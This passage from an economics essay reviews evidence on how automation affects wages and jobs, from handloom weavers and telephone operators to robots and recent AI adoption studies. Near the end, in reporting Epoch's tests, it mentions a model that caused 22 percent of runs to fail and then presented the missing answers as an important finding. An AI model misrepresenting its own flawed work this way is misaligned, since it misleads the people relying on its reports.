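One reason is that cheap cloth did little to raise demand for other work. The earlier fall in yarn prices had created jobs in weaving, but by then machines did most of the spinning, so cheaper weaving could not create many spinning jobs. Clothing was also a small part of household spending, so lower prices left people with only a little more to spend on other things.

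The other reason is that workers had little bargaining power. The law stopped them from bargaining collectively, and fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832. Factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit each other's mills. Machines also let owners replace skilled men with women and children, whom they could pay less. Acemoglu and Johnson say that workers' prospects improved from about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new tasks and workers gained votes and stronger unions. Because these changes happened at the same time, the history can't show how much each one helped.

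Wages in the country as a whole are harder to judge because economic historians broadly agree about money wages but not about prices, partly because they disagree about how much of their budget families spent on bread. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 51 percent according to Gregory Clark, 25 percent according to Robert Allen and 21 percent according to Charles Feinstein. All three find little or no growth in the decades before 1815. The evidence therefore points to a long stagnation, not an across-the-board fall. Automation may not have been the main cause of the stagnation, since cotton made up only 7 to 8 percent of the British economy around 1812, and war, bad harvests and rapid population growth also held living standards down.

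David Ricardo formed his first, optimistic opinion of machinery after the good years for weavers. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce demand for labor, but Ricardo disagreed. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on poor relief, which heard much evidence of low pay. That August, troops broke up a huge demonstration in Manchester, where weavers' grievances had fed demands for political reform. By 1821 Ricardo was writing that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labor. Acemoglu and Johnson infer that the weavers changed his mind. This is plausible, but nobody has found a document in which he gives that reason.

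### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed equipment that let callers in over half of the network dial for themselves. AT&T switched one city at a time, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't. The main sample has about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a switch.

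To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow women from one census to the next, even if they married and changed their names. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighborhood. Ten years later, operators over 25 whose city had switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than those whose city hadn't. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and the typical pay in their occupations was 5 to 6 percent lower. This measure leaves out pay cuts within an occupation, so it may understate the loss.

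Women who reached working age after the switch did better, and were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. The youngest women were the most likely to go into restaurants, and typical pay in the occupations of those under 21 was about 2 percent lower.

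Dial telephones eliminated about 2 percent of young women's jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell in the jobs young women took instead, but their data can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. That range is too wide to show whether the extra job seekers lowered wages. Even if each 1 percent increase in the number of women looking for other work had cut pay by 1 percent, wages would have fallen by only about 2 percent.

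The stable employment is still surprising, because dial telephones did little for the rest of the economy. Telephone charges usually rose when a city switched to dialing, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the women who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Employment held up less well when employers had fewer new uses for these workers, as in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

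But this pattern also fits the ranked list of problems. A survey of the plumbers' town would also have recorded mending noisy pipes as new work. Wage data could distinguish valuable new work from work that employers had previously thought not worth paying for, but the data here are too imprecise to do so.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

An industrial robot is a machine that runs without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different physical tasks, such as welding and packing. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied how robots affected American commuting zones, which are local areas that approximate labor markets, between 1990 and 2007. The country added about one robot per thousand workers in that period, mostly in a few industries such as carmaking, so places that had specialized in those industries were more exposed.

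A factory might buy robots because it is struggling, which would make robots look harmful even if they weren't. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They also checked that the exposed areas had not been doing worse before 1990.

They estimate that the average increase in robots reduced wages by 0.77 percent and the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs. Some of these were in construction, shops and personal services, because people who had lost work or pay spent less. Other kinds of computer equipment and machinery had no such effect, as the task model predicts for machines that don't take over people's tasks.

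In Germany, by contrast, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that new service jobs fully replaced the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated. Existing workers tended to stay at their plants and take on new tasks, often in better jobs than before. The harm fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and more often chose college over vocational training. Retraining within firms and laws that make dismissals expensive, both mentioned in the same economists' 2018 slides, *Adjusting to Robots*, help explain why so few people lost their jobs.

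In Germany, pay fared worse than employment. In *German Robots*, an earlier version of their study, Dauth and colleagues concluded that robots raised productivity but not wages overall. Machine operators with mid-level skills lost earnings, while highly skilled managers gained. The 2018 slides report that wages and labor's share of income fell.

The most favorable estimate comes from the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across several countries. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, they found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. An industry's average wage can rise when low-skilled employment falls because the average no longer includes the low-paid workers who have left.

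### What comparisons leave out

If half of a country's workers live in areas with robots, and their pay falls by 1 percent relative to pay in the other areas, the country's average pay may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

| Change in pay in areas with robots | Change in pay in areas without | National average |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 0% | −0.5% |
| +1% | +2% | +1.5% |
| −3% | −2% | −2.5% |

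Robots can affect wages in areas that don't use them. When robots make cars cheaper, real wages rise everywhere, including in the comparison areas, so the local comparison overstates the national loss. But if people who lose their jobs move and compete for work in the comparison areas, pay falls there too, and the comparison understates the loss. The argument about the marginal task predicts crowding across the whole economy, which a regional comparison can miss.

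Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use a model to estimate national effects from local ones. Once they account for cheaper goods and for the robot income that people in other areas receive, their estimate of the wage loss falls to 0.42 percent for each extra robot per thousand workers, and their estimate of the job loss falls from six per robot to 3.3. These national estimates depend on the model's assumptions about trade between areas as well as on the local data. Dauth and colleagues also say in their slides that they need a model to get from local effects to national ones.

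Comparisons between groups of workers have the same limitation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo grouped American workers by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how much each group had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Pay for the groups that had specialized more in this work fell relative to pay for other groups. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to these relative declines. The pattern remained when they accounted for weaker unions and greater market power.

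Feigenbaum and Gross point out that such a broad measure makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one technology, or to separate the effects on existing workers from those on future ones. The measure also can't show what happened to the average wage. If every group's wage had grown by an extra 20 percent, the gaps between groups, and automation's part in them, would be the same.

Real pay fell for many less educated Americans after 1980, and automation probably contributed. Economists have to rely on models to estimate automation's effect on the average wage, and their results differ. In the simulation by Moll and colleagues, automation slightly lowers the average wage, while Autor and Kausik attribute part of the growth in the average wage to the falling labor share.

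### Which tasks disappear from a job

Automation can leave people with more valuable or less valuable work, depending on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. Because they wanted to explain pay, they couldn't use it to measure how much expertise each task requires, so they used the words in official job descriptions. They counted a task as expert if its description uses words that are rare in ordinary English and belong mostly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new.

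When an occupation lost its simpler tasks, its pay rose relative to other occupations and its employment fell; the opposite happened when it lost its expert tasks. In their later essay, Autor and Thompson estimate that pay rose 18 percent for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ) of added expertise. Apart from the effect of expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to employ fewer people, but their pay didn't fall.

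Autor and Thompson attribute these results to how many people can do the remaining tasks. They acknowledge that more productive workers may have met all the demand for what the occupation produces, which could also explain why employment falls when machines take over the simple tasks.

An occupation can lose its expert tasks first and its simple ones later. At companies such as Amazon, warehouse software took over the planning and tracking and left people to lift and carry. Robots are now starting to do this work too, and the jobs that remain may be fewer but require more skill and pay better.

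Higher pay in an occupation doesn't mean that the people who used to work in it are better off. This matters when comparing accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose pay moved in opposite directions.

| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

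Pay is in constant dollars. Average pay across the two occupations rose by about 11 percent in 38 years. If the number of workers in each had stayed the same, these pay rates would have produced a rise of about 25 percent. So the shift of employment toward inventory work canceled more than half of the gain. (This is arithmetic and not a forecast of what would have happened, because the number of workers also affects pay.)

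The work left to accounting clerks therefore became more valuable, but fewer people could get it. For workers as a whole, the outcome depends on what those who couldn't get it did instead. Autor and Thompson can't determine that outcome with this test, because they measure each occupation against the average for the economy.

### When automation removes the first step of a career

Simple tasks can also be valuable because workers learn from them. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) show how automating junior work can lower average wages in the long run, even with competitive markets, constant returns to scale and no shortage of worthwhile problems.

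In this model, people choose between two kinds of career. One has a ladder, where only people who have done junior work can do senior work. The other pays the same throughout. If a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a junior, junior pay falls a little and senior pay rises by the same amount, because seniors now have cheaper help. The table gives an example in thousands of dollars a year. In it, people starting their careers value a dollar earned in the second half at 40 cents, equivalent to an interest rate of about 4.7 percent a year over 20 years.

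| Career | First half | Second half | Average pay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ladder, before automation | 40 | 75 | 57.5 | 70.0 |
| With a ladder, after automation | 38 | 77 | 57.5 | 68.8 |
| Without a ladder | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70.0 |

Before automation, this worker was indifferent between the two careers. Afterward, more of the ladder's pay comes later, which makes it less attractive, so the worker takes the other job. Their average pay drops from 57.5 to 50. Nobody else's average pay has changed, so the average for the economy falls. Total output also falls, because in this model workers receive all the output that remains after firms have paid for the machines.

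Senior pay rises, which is consistent with Caselli and Manning's theorem that some type of worker must gain. Average pay falls because fewer people become senior. Those who would have become senior choose less valuable work before anyone has dismissed them, and the pay for that work doesn't have to fall.

Output also rises before it falls, because at first the economy still has all the experienced workers it trained before the machines came. These workers clearly gain, because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevented the later fall in output would make someone worse off. Automating senior work has the opposite effect, because it makes the early years of a career pay relatively better.

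If machines cut costs enough, output rises despite the loss of experience. Asriyan and colleagues apply the model to American robots, treating people outside the labor force as the group without a career ladder. They estimate that robots could do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones. If robots cut costs by 30 percent, a figure from Acemoglu and Restrepo, long-run output in the model rises by 2.6 percent. It would rise by about 3.5 percent if people did not move away from careers that build experience.

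The model also predicts that the share of people outside the labor force rises by 4.5 percentage points. Among American men aged 20 to 59, the actual rise between 1980 and 2019 was 4.6 points. The prediction would leave almost none of that rise to the other causes that Asriyan and colleagues mention, so the predicted effect is probably too large.

They also tested the idea on American industries, using census data from 1970 to 2020. They compared industries that were equally exposed to robots overall but differed in junior bias, meaning how concentrated that exposure was among younger workers. An industry with one standard deviation more junior bias lost about 10 percent more of its employment after 1980. Its workforce also grew older, and pay rose more steeply over a career.

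All three results fit the model, but they don't show that people avoided these careers. Firms that need fewer juniors will hire fewer young people even if just as many apply, which would also make the workforce older and hold down starting pay. A better test would be whether young people chose other careers before the openings disappeared. The industry comparison also doesn't measure average wages nationwide.

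### Did displaced workers end up in less valuable work?

If the argument about the marginal task is right, people who lose work to machines will move to jobs that are worth less, and pay will then fall for everyone who competes with them, including people who already had those jobs.

The evidence for the first prediction is good. Telephone operators moved to lower-paid occupations, and some of the young women who would have replaced them became waitresses. The evidence for the second is much weaker. Handloom weaving is the closest match, because people kept crowding into a trade that was easy to enter, and pay fell for everyone in it. But spinning machines had displaced many of these newcomers while weaving was booming, so they first moved to better-paid work. Inventory clerks' pay also fell as their numbers grew, but the job had become easier, which would have attracted people from other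 occupations even if no machine had displaced them.

Lost bargaining power fits the evidence from the cotton factories better. Productivity there grew enormously and the workers kept their jobs, but their real pay barely rose for decades. Moving to less valuable work can't explain that, though competition from poor handloom weavers may have helped employers keep pay low. In the United States, automation is still linked to relative pay after accounting for weaker unions, so lost bargaining power is probably not the whole explanation there.

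New tasks best explain why German factory workers stayed with their employers and moved into better jobs. Autor and three colleagues find that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people have the expertise they require, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* Building war plants in the 1940s, for example, seems to have helped local Americans move into better-paid, more skilled work. But the premium goes to people who acquire the new expertise, and Autor and Thompson note that these are usually not the people whose old expertise lost its value.

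Each of these episodes was also small relative to the whole economy. Robots numbered a few per thousand workers, and dial telephones removed about 2 percent of the jobs of one group of women. Displaced workers could spread across many other jobs, so an extra worker would have lowered the value of the marginal task very little. Any general fall in pay would have been too small to detect, so its absence from these studies is weak evidence about what would happen if machines took over a large share of all work within a few years.

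## What the use of AI shows so far

AI has reached far more workers than industrial robots or dial telephones did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that nearly half of American workers used it, according to surveys from 2024 and 2025. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danes in 11 occupations where AI chatbots can save time, including accounting, teaching and software development. They found that use depended heavily on the employer (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026).

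| What the employer does about chatbots | Workers who have used one at work | Workers who use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encourages their use | 76% | 18% |
| Encourages their use, provides one and trains staff | 93% | 28% |

Many of these people use AI for only a small part of their work. In an earlier version of the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that chatbots saved an average of 3 percent of working time. The estimates that Korinek and colleagues used for mid-2026 imply that people in the United States use AI in about 1.4 percent of all work.

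If machines had taken over all of that 1.4 percent, and the displaced workers had moved down a list of problems as steep as the one in the main example, wages would now be about 1.4 percent lower than without AI. In that example, replacing one worker in a hundred lowered the wage by 1 percent. Less than a year of normal wage growth would hide a loss of that size. Economists can't yet tell from national wage figures whether the argument is right, so they compare workers who are more and less affected by AI.

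### Experiments inside firms

The clearest evidence that AI raises output comes from firms that gave it to some workers before others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. Humlum and Vestergaard report that experiments with other chatbots have also found larger gains for people with less expertise.

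Such an experiment doesn't show what support agents will earn in the market. If agents everywhere earn $20 an hour and one company's agents become 15 percent faster, the company can keep paying them $20, because they could still get only $20 elsewhere.

If every company then adopts the assistant, agents' wages could rise or fall. Companies that want the same number of problems solved will need only 87 agents instead of 100. The other 13 will have to find different work, and every agent's pay will depend partly on what that work is worth. But if cheaper support leads companies to offer over 15 percent more of it, they will need more agents than before. One company's experiment can't show which will happen, because it changes neither the total demand for support nor the other jobs open to agents.

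The larger gains for beginners could also lower pay for experienced agents. If a new agent with the assistant does nearly as well as an experienced one, the company has less reason to pay extra for experience. Althoff and Reichardt included this effect, simplification, in their model.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records cover many firms, so they can show changes that an experiment in one company would miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure, which is roughly the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

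After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. In data to July 2025, this gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the firms studied grew by about 6 percent.

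The firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more. The losses were greatest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them (automation). Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work (augmentation).

Pay barely changed by comparison. Among young new hires, inflation-adjusted starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure to AI. People who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises, but this was true at every age. However, the records cover only base pay, not the bonuses and company shares that matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

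AI may not be the only cause of the fall in hiring. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT was released. But by November 2022 they had returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019, so the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain the three years of decline that followed.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so this adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect.

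The effect may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Lower pay in exposed jobs

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds almost the reverse in knowledge-intensive American industries such as finance and information, with lower pay and no detectable loss of jobs. The table compares an occupation more exposed to AI than 90 percent of the others with one more exposed than only 10 percent.

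| Measure of pay | Change relative to the less exposed occupation |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Pay in new positions, 2026 | −10.8% |

Pay for new positions can change faster than pay for existing staff, which may explain why the last two figures are larger. But the 10.8 percent fall is larger than the fall at any level of seniority. Starting pay fell by 7.5 percent in junior positions, 3.2 percent in mid-level ones and an insignificant 1.8 percent in senior ones, so the overall figure may partly reflect a change in the mix of positions.

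The direction of the estimated change in the median wage is more reliable than its size, which depends on how much weight each occupation gets. With the main weights, which make exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable, the fall has averaged 4.6 percent since 2023. Without that adjustment, the coefficients imply a fall of about 1.3 percent, and with a different version of it, nearly 7 percent.

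The first version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), estimated that average pay in exposed firms had fallen by 4.5 percent relative to other firms, and starting pay for juniors by 6.3 percent. It described this as causal evidence. The new version compares occupations within the same firm, adds official wage data and describes the main results as associations.

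These results are hard to reconcile with the payroll records. Azar and colleagues take most of their starting wages from a company that estimates them using job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, while ADP records what firms actually pay. Errors in those estimates can't fully explain the difference, because advertised pay fell too. The large firms in the ADP sample can't explain it either, because Azar and colleagues find the biggest falls in large firms. However, they study a narrower set of industries, and comparing jobs within a firm removes differences between firms that could hide a fall.

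Other studies also disagree. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, found no relationship between exposure to AI and pay growth across 205 occupations. It also reported that average weekly pay has risen 8.5 percent since fall 2022 in the most exposed tenth of industries, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. That is weak evidence that AI has helped people in these industries, because average pay also rises when firms hire fewer low-paid juniors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) measured how people use AI in 321 occupations instead of what it could do. According to Esther Smith (2026), the paper found that real wage growth after 2023 was about 6.7 percent slower in jobs where people use AI, with no measurable loss of jobs.

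The largest estimate comes from China. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to generative AI to a 17.5 percent fall in wages in 2023. The estimate for 2024 is about half as large and not statistically significant. The 2023 result holds after the study's checks for other shocks, but AI alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall in the first year and such a quick recovery.

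#### Why pay might fall without job losses

In Azar and colleagues' data, people in jobs highly exposed to AI became less likely to move straight to another employer. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, or more than a quarter. These workers didn't become more likely to drop out of work. Azar and colleagues conclude that they have fewer good alternatives, which lets firms pay them less.

Workers also became less likely to quit over low pay, so employers may be able to pay them further below their marginal product. Wages could then fall even if the work was worth as much as before. But with marginal products unchanged, the illustrative formula that Azar and colleagues use implies that pay would fall by about 6 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs and about 7 percent in the least exposed fifth. That would have narrowed the gap they are trying to explain.

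Like the regional comparisons of robots, all these studies can miss a fall in pay that affects all workers. A relative fall like the one Azar and colleagues find suggests that barriers between occupations keep at least part of any loss within the exposed occupations.

### Users and non-users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard link survey answers about AI use to official records of each person's pay and hours. Chatbot users earn 4 to 9 percent more than similar non-users in the same occupation, but they already did before ChatGPT was released. Their earnings have grown no faster or slower than those of non-users since then. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent in either direction. The 2025 version of the study ruled out anything above 1 percent.

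There was also no effect among people who use a chatbot every day, or among those who say it saves them over an hour a day. Hiring and employment have been much the same at firms that encourage chatbots as at other firms.

Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too, but no more at firms that adopted chatbots than at firms that didn't. AI may not be the cause, or firms may be hiring fewer junior workers because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their method would understate the effect if firms were responding to expectations.

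The limit of 2 percent is large relative to the small gain that employers could have passed on to workers. If chatbots save 3 percent of working time, workers could have received half of that as higher pay without the study detecting it.

A bigger limitation is that the study would miss a fall in pay that affected users and non-users equally. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and give several reasons to think it is small. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20 percent. Firms that adopted chatbots didn't shed workers who could have competed for other jobs, and almost all non-users said AI had not affected their pay.

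These are good reasons to think AI had little effect on Danish wages through December 2024, when the data end, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of the much more capable AI of 2026.

In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupations since ChatGPT's release, mostly into IT support and office work. Those who switched moved to occupations that pay better on average, and their earnings grew by 12 percentage points more than other workers'. They seem to have moved to work that is worth more than what they did before.

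But the survey included only people who were working in the 11 exposed occupations in June 2024. It can show moves into those occupations, but it would have missed someone who had left accounting for a worse job outside them. Most of those who moved probably did so by choice, so they are also a poor guide to what happens when a machine takes someone's work.

### What happened to freelancers

Freelancers agree on a new price for each job, so their earnings can respond to AI faster than salaries. Xiang Hui and colleagues compared freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, before and after new AI tools appeared in 2022. Those in occupations more exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*.

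Together these figures imply that earnings per contract fell by about 3 percent. Clients may have paid less for the same work or offered smaller jobs, or freelancers may have switched to lower-paid kinds of work. Only the last would match the prediction that displaced people move to less valuable tasks. These averages can't show which happened. Researchers would have to track each freelancer's type of work and hourly rate from one contract to the next, as well as what people earned after leaving the platform.

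Freelancers who had earned more in the past lost a larger share of their income. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that for every 1 percent more a freelancer had earned in the past, monthly income fell by a further 1.7 percent. This rate can't hold over a wide range, since a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another would lose more than their entire income. Still, the direction of the result suggests that AI affected valuable work as well as cheap, simple jobs.

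One explanation is that clients now see less difference between freelancers. An expert writer can't charge much more than a beginner if clients think a beginner with a chatbot is good enough. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) measured how well the skills, experience and hourly rates in Upwork profiles predict demand from clients. After ChatGPT's release, skills and experience mattered less and price mattered more in the kinds of work more exposed to AI. If AI makes workers more interchangeable, it strengthens one of the conditions under which the marginal task sets everyone's pay.

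Later reports suggest larger losses, though they are less reliable. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* cites research that found demand for freelance writers fell by up to 30 percent and the earnings of freelancers highly exposed to AI fell by up to 14 percent. Mediabistro's *Go Freelance* cites a count of 2.2 million Upwork projects that showed writing jobs fell by 32 percent in 2025. Eleven of the platform's twelve main types of work shrank that year, so AI may not be the only reason writing jobs fell.

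Some freelancers have moved to new work that AI created. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of the marketplace Freelancer.com, mentions reports of people with the right skills concentrating on AI-related jobs. According to Upwork's own figures, reported by Allwork.Space, freelancers who use AI earn 34 percent more an hour than those who don't. AI may not have caused that difference. In Denmark, chatbot users already earned more than others before chatbots were available.

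### The tasks that people keep

In the newest tests of AI at work, people keep the tasks that require judgment and check what the AI produces. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

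Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 percent as a failure, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, a model set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs it was testing could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including newer ones, still did not meet the standard on any of the tasks.

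AI that needs this much checking leaves most jobs with people, much like the non-autonomous AI in Garicano's model. But this can change quickly for a single task. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

In the Danish survey, most chatbot users put the time they save into other parts of their job. Where employers promote chatbots, about 17 percent of users have taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involve producing material with AI, 35 percent involve checking its quality or compliance with rules, and 26 percent involve fitting AI into the way the workplace operates.

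In the task model, new tasks raise wages because firms adopt them only if they add to output. Some of the new tasks that AI creates may not add to output. Many teachers, including some who have never used a chatbot, now spend time checking whether students used AI to write their homework. This work takes judgment, but it mostly protects the value that homework already had. In Denmark, the earnings of workers with new AI-related tasks haven't grown faster than those of other workers.

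The price buyers pay for work is a better guide to its value than how difficult the work is for machines. Some of this evidence is encouraging for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Azar and colleagues find that new employees who list AI skills have starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than otherwise similar colleagues. But starting pay in a job tends to fall as more of the people doing it report those skills, so the premium may depend on few people having them.

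Some tasks may also stay with people because they are worth too little to automate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a leading model. If the model costs $5 to do a task worth $3, nobody will use it for that task, however well it does the job. A cheaper model may take over the task later. Until then, it could stay with people for the same reason that the plumbers ended up mending noisy pipes.
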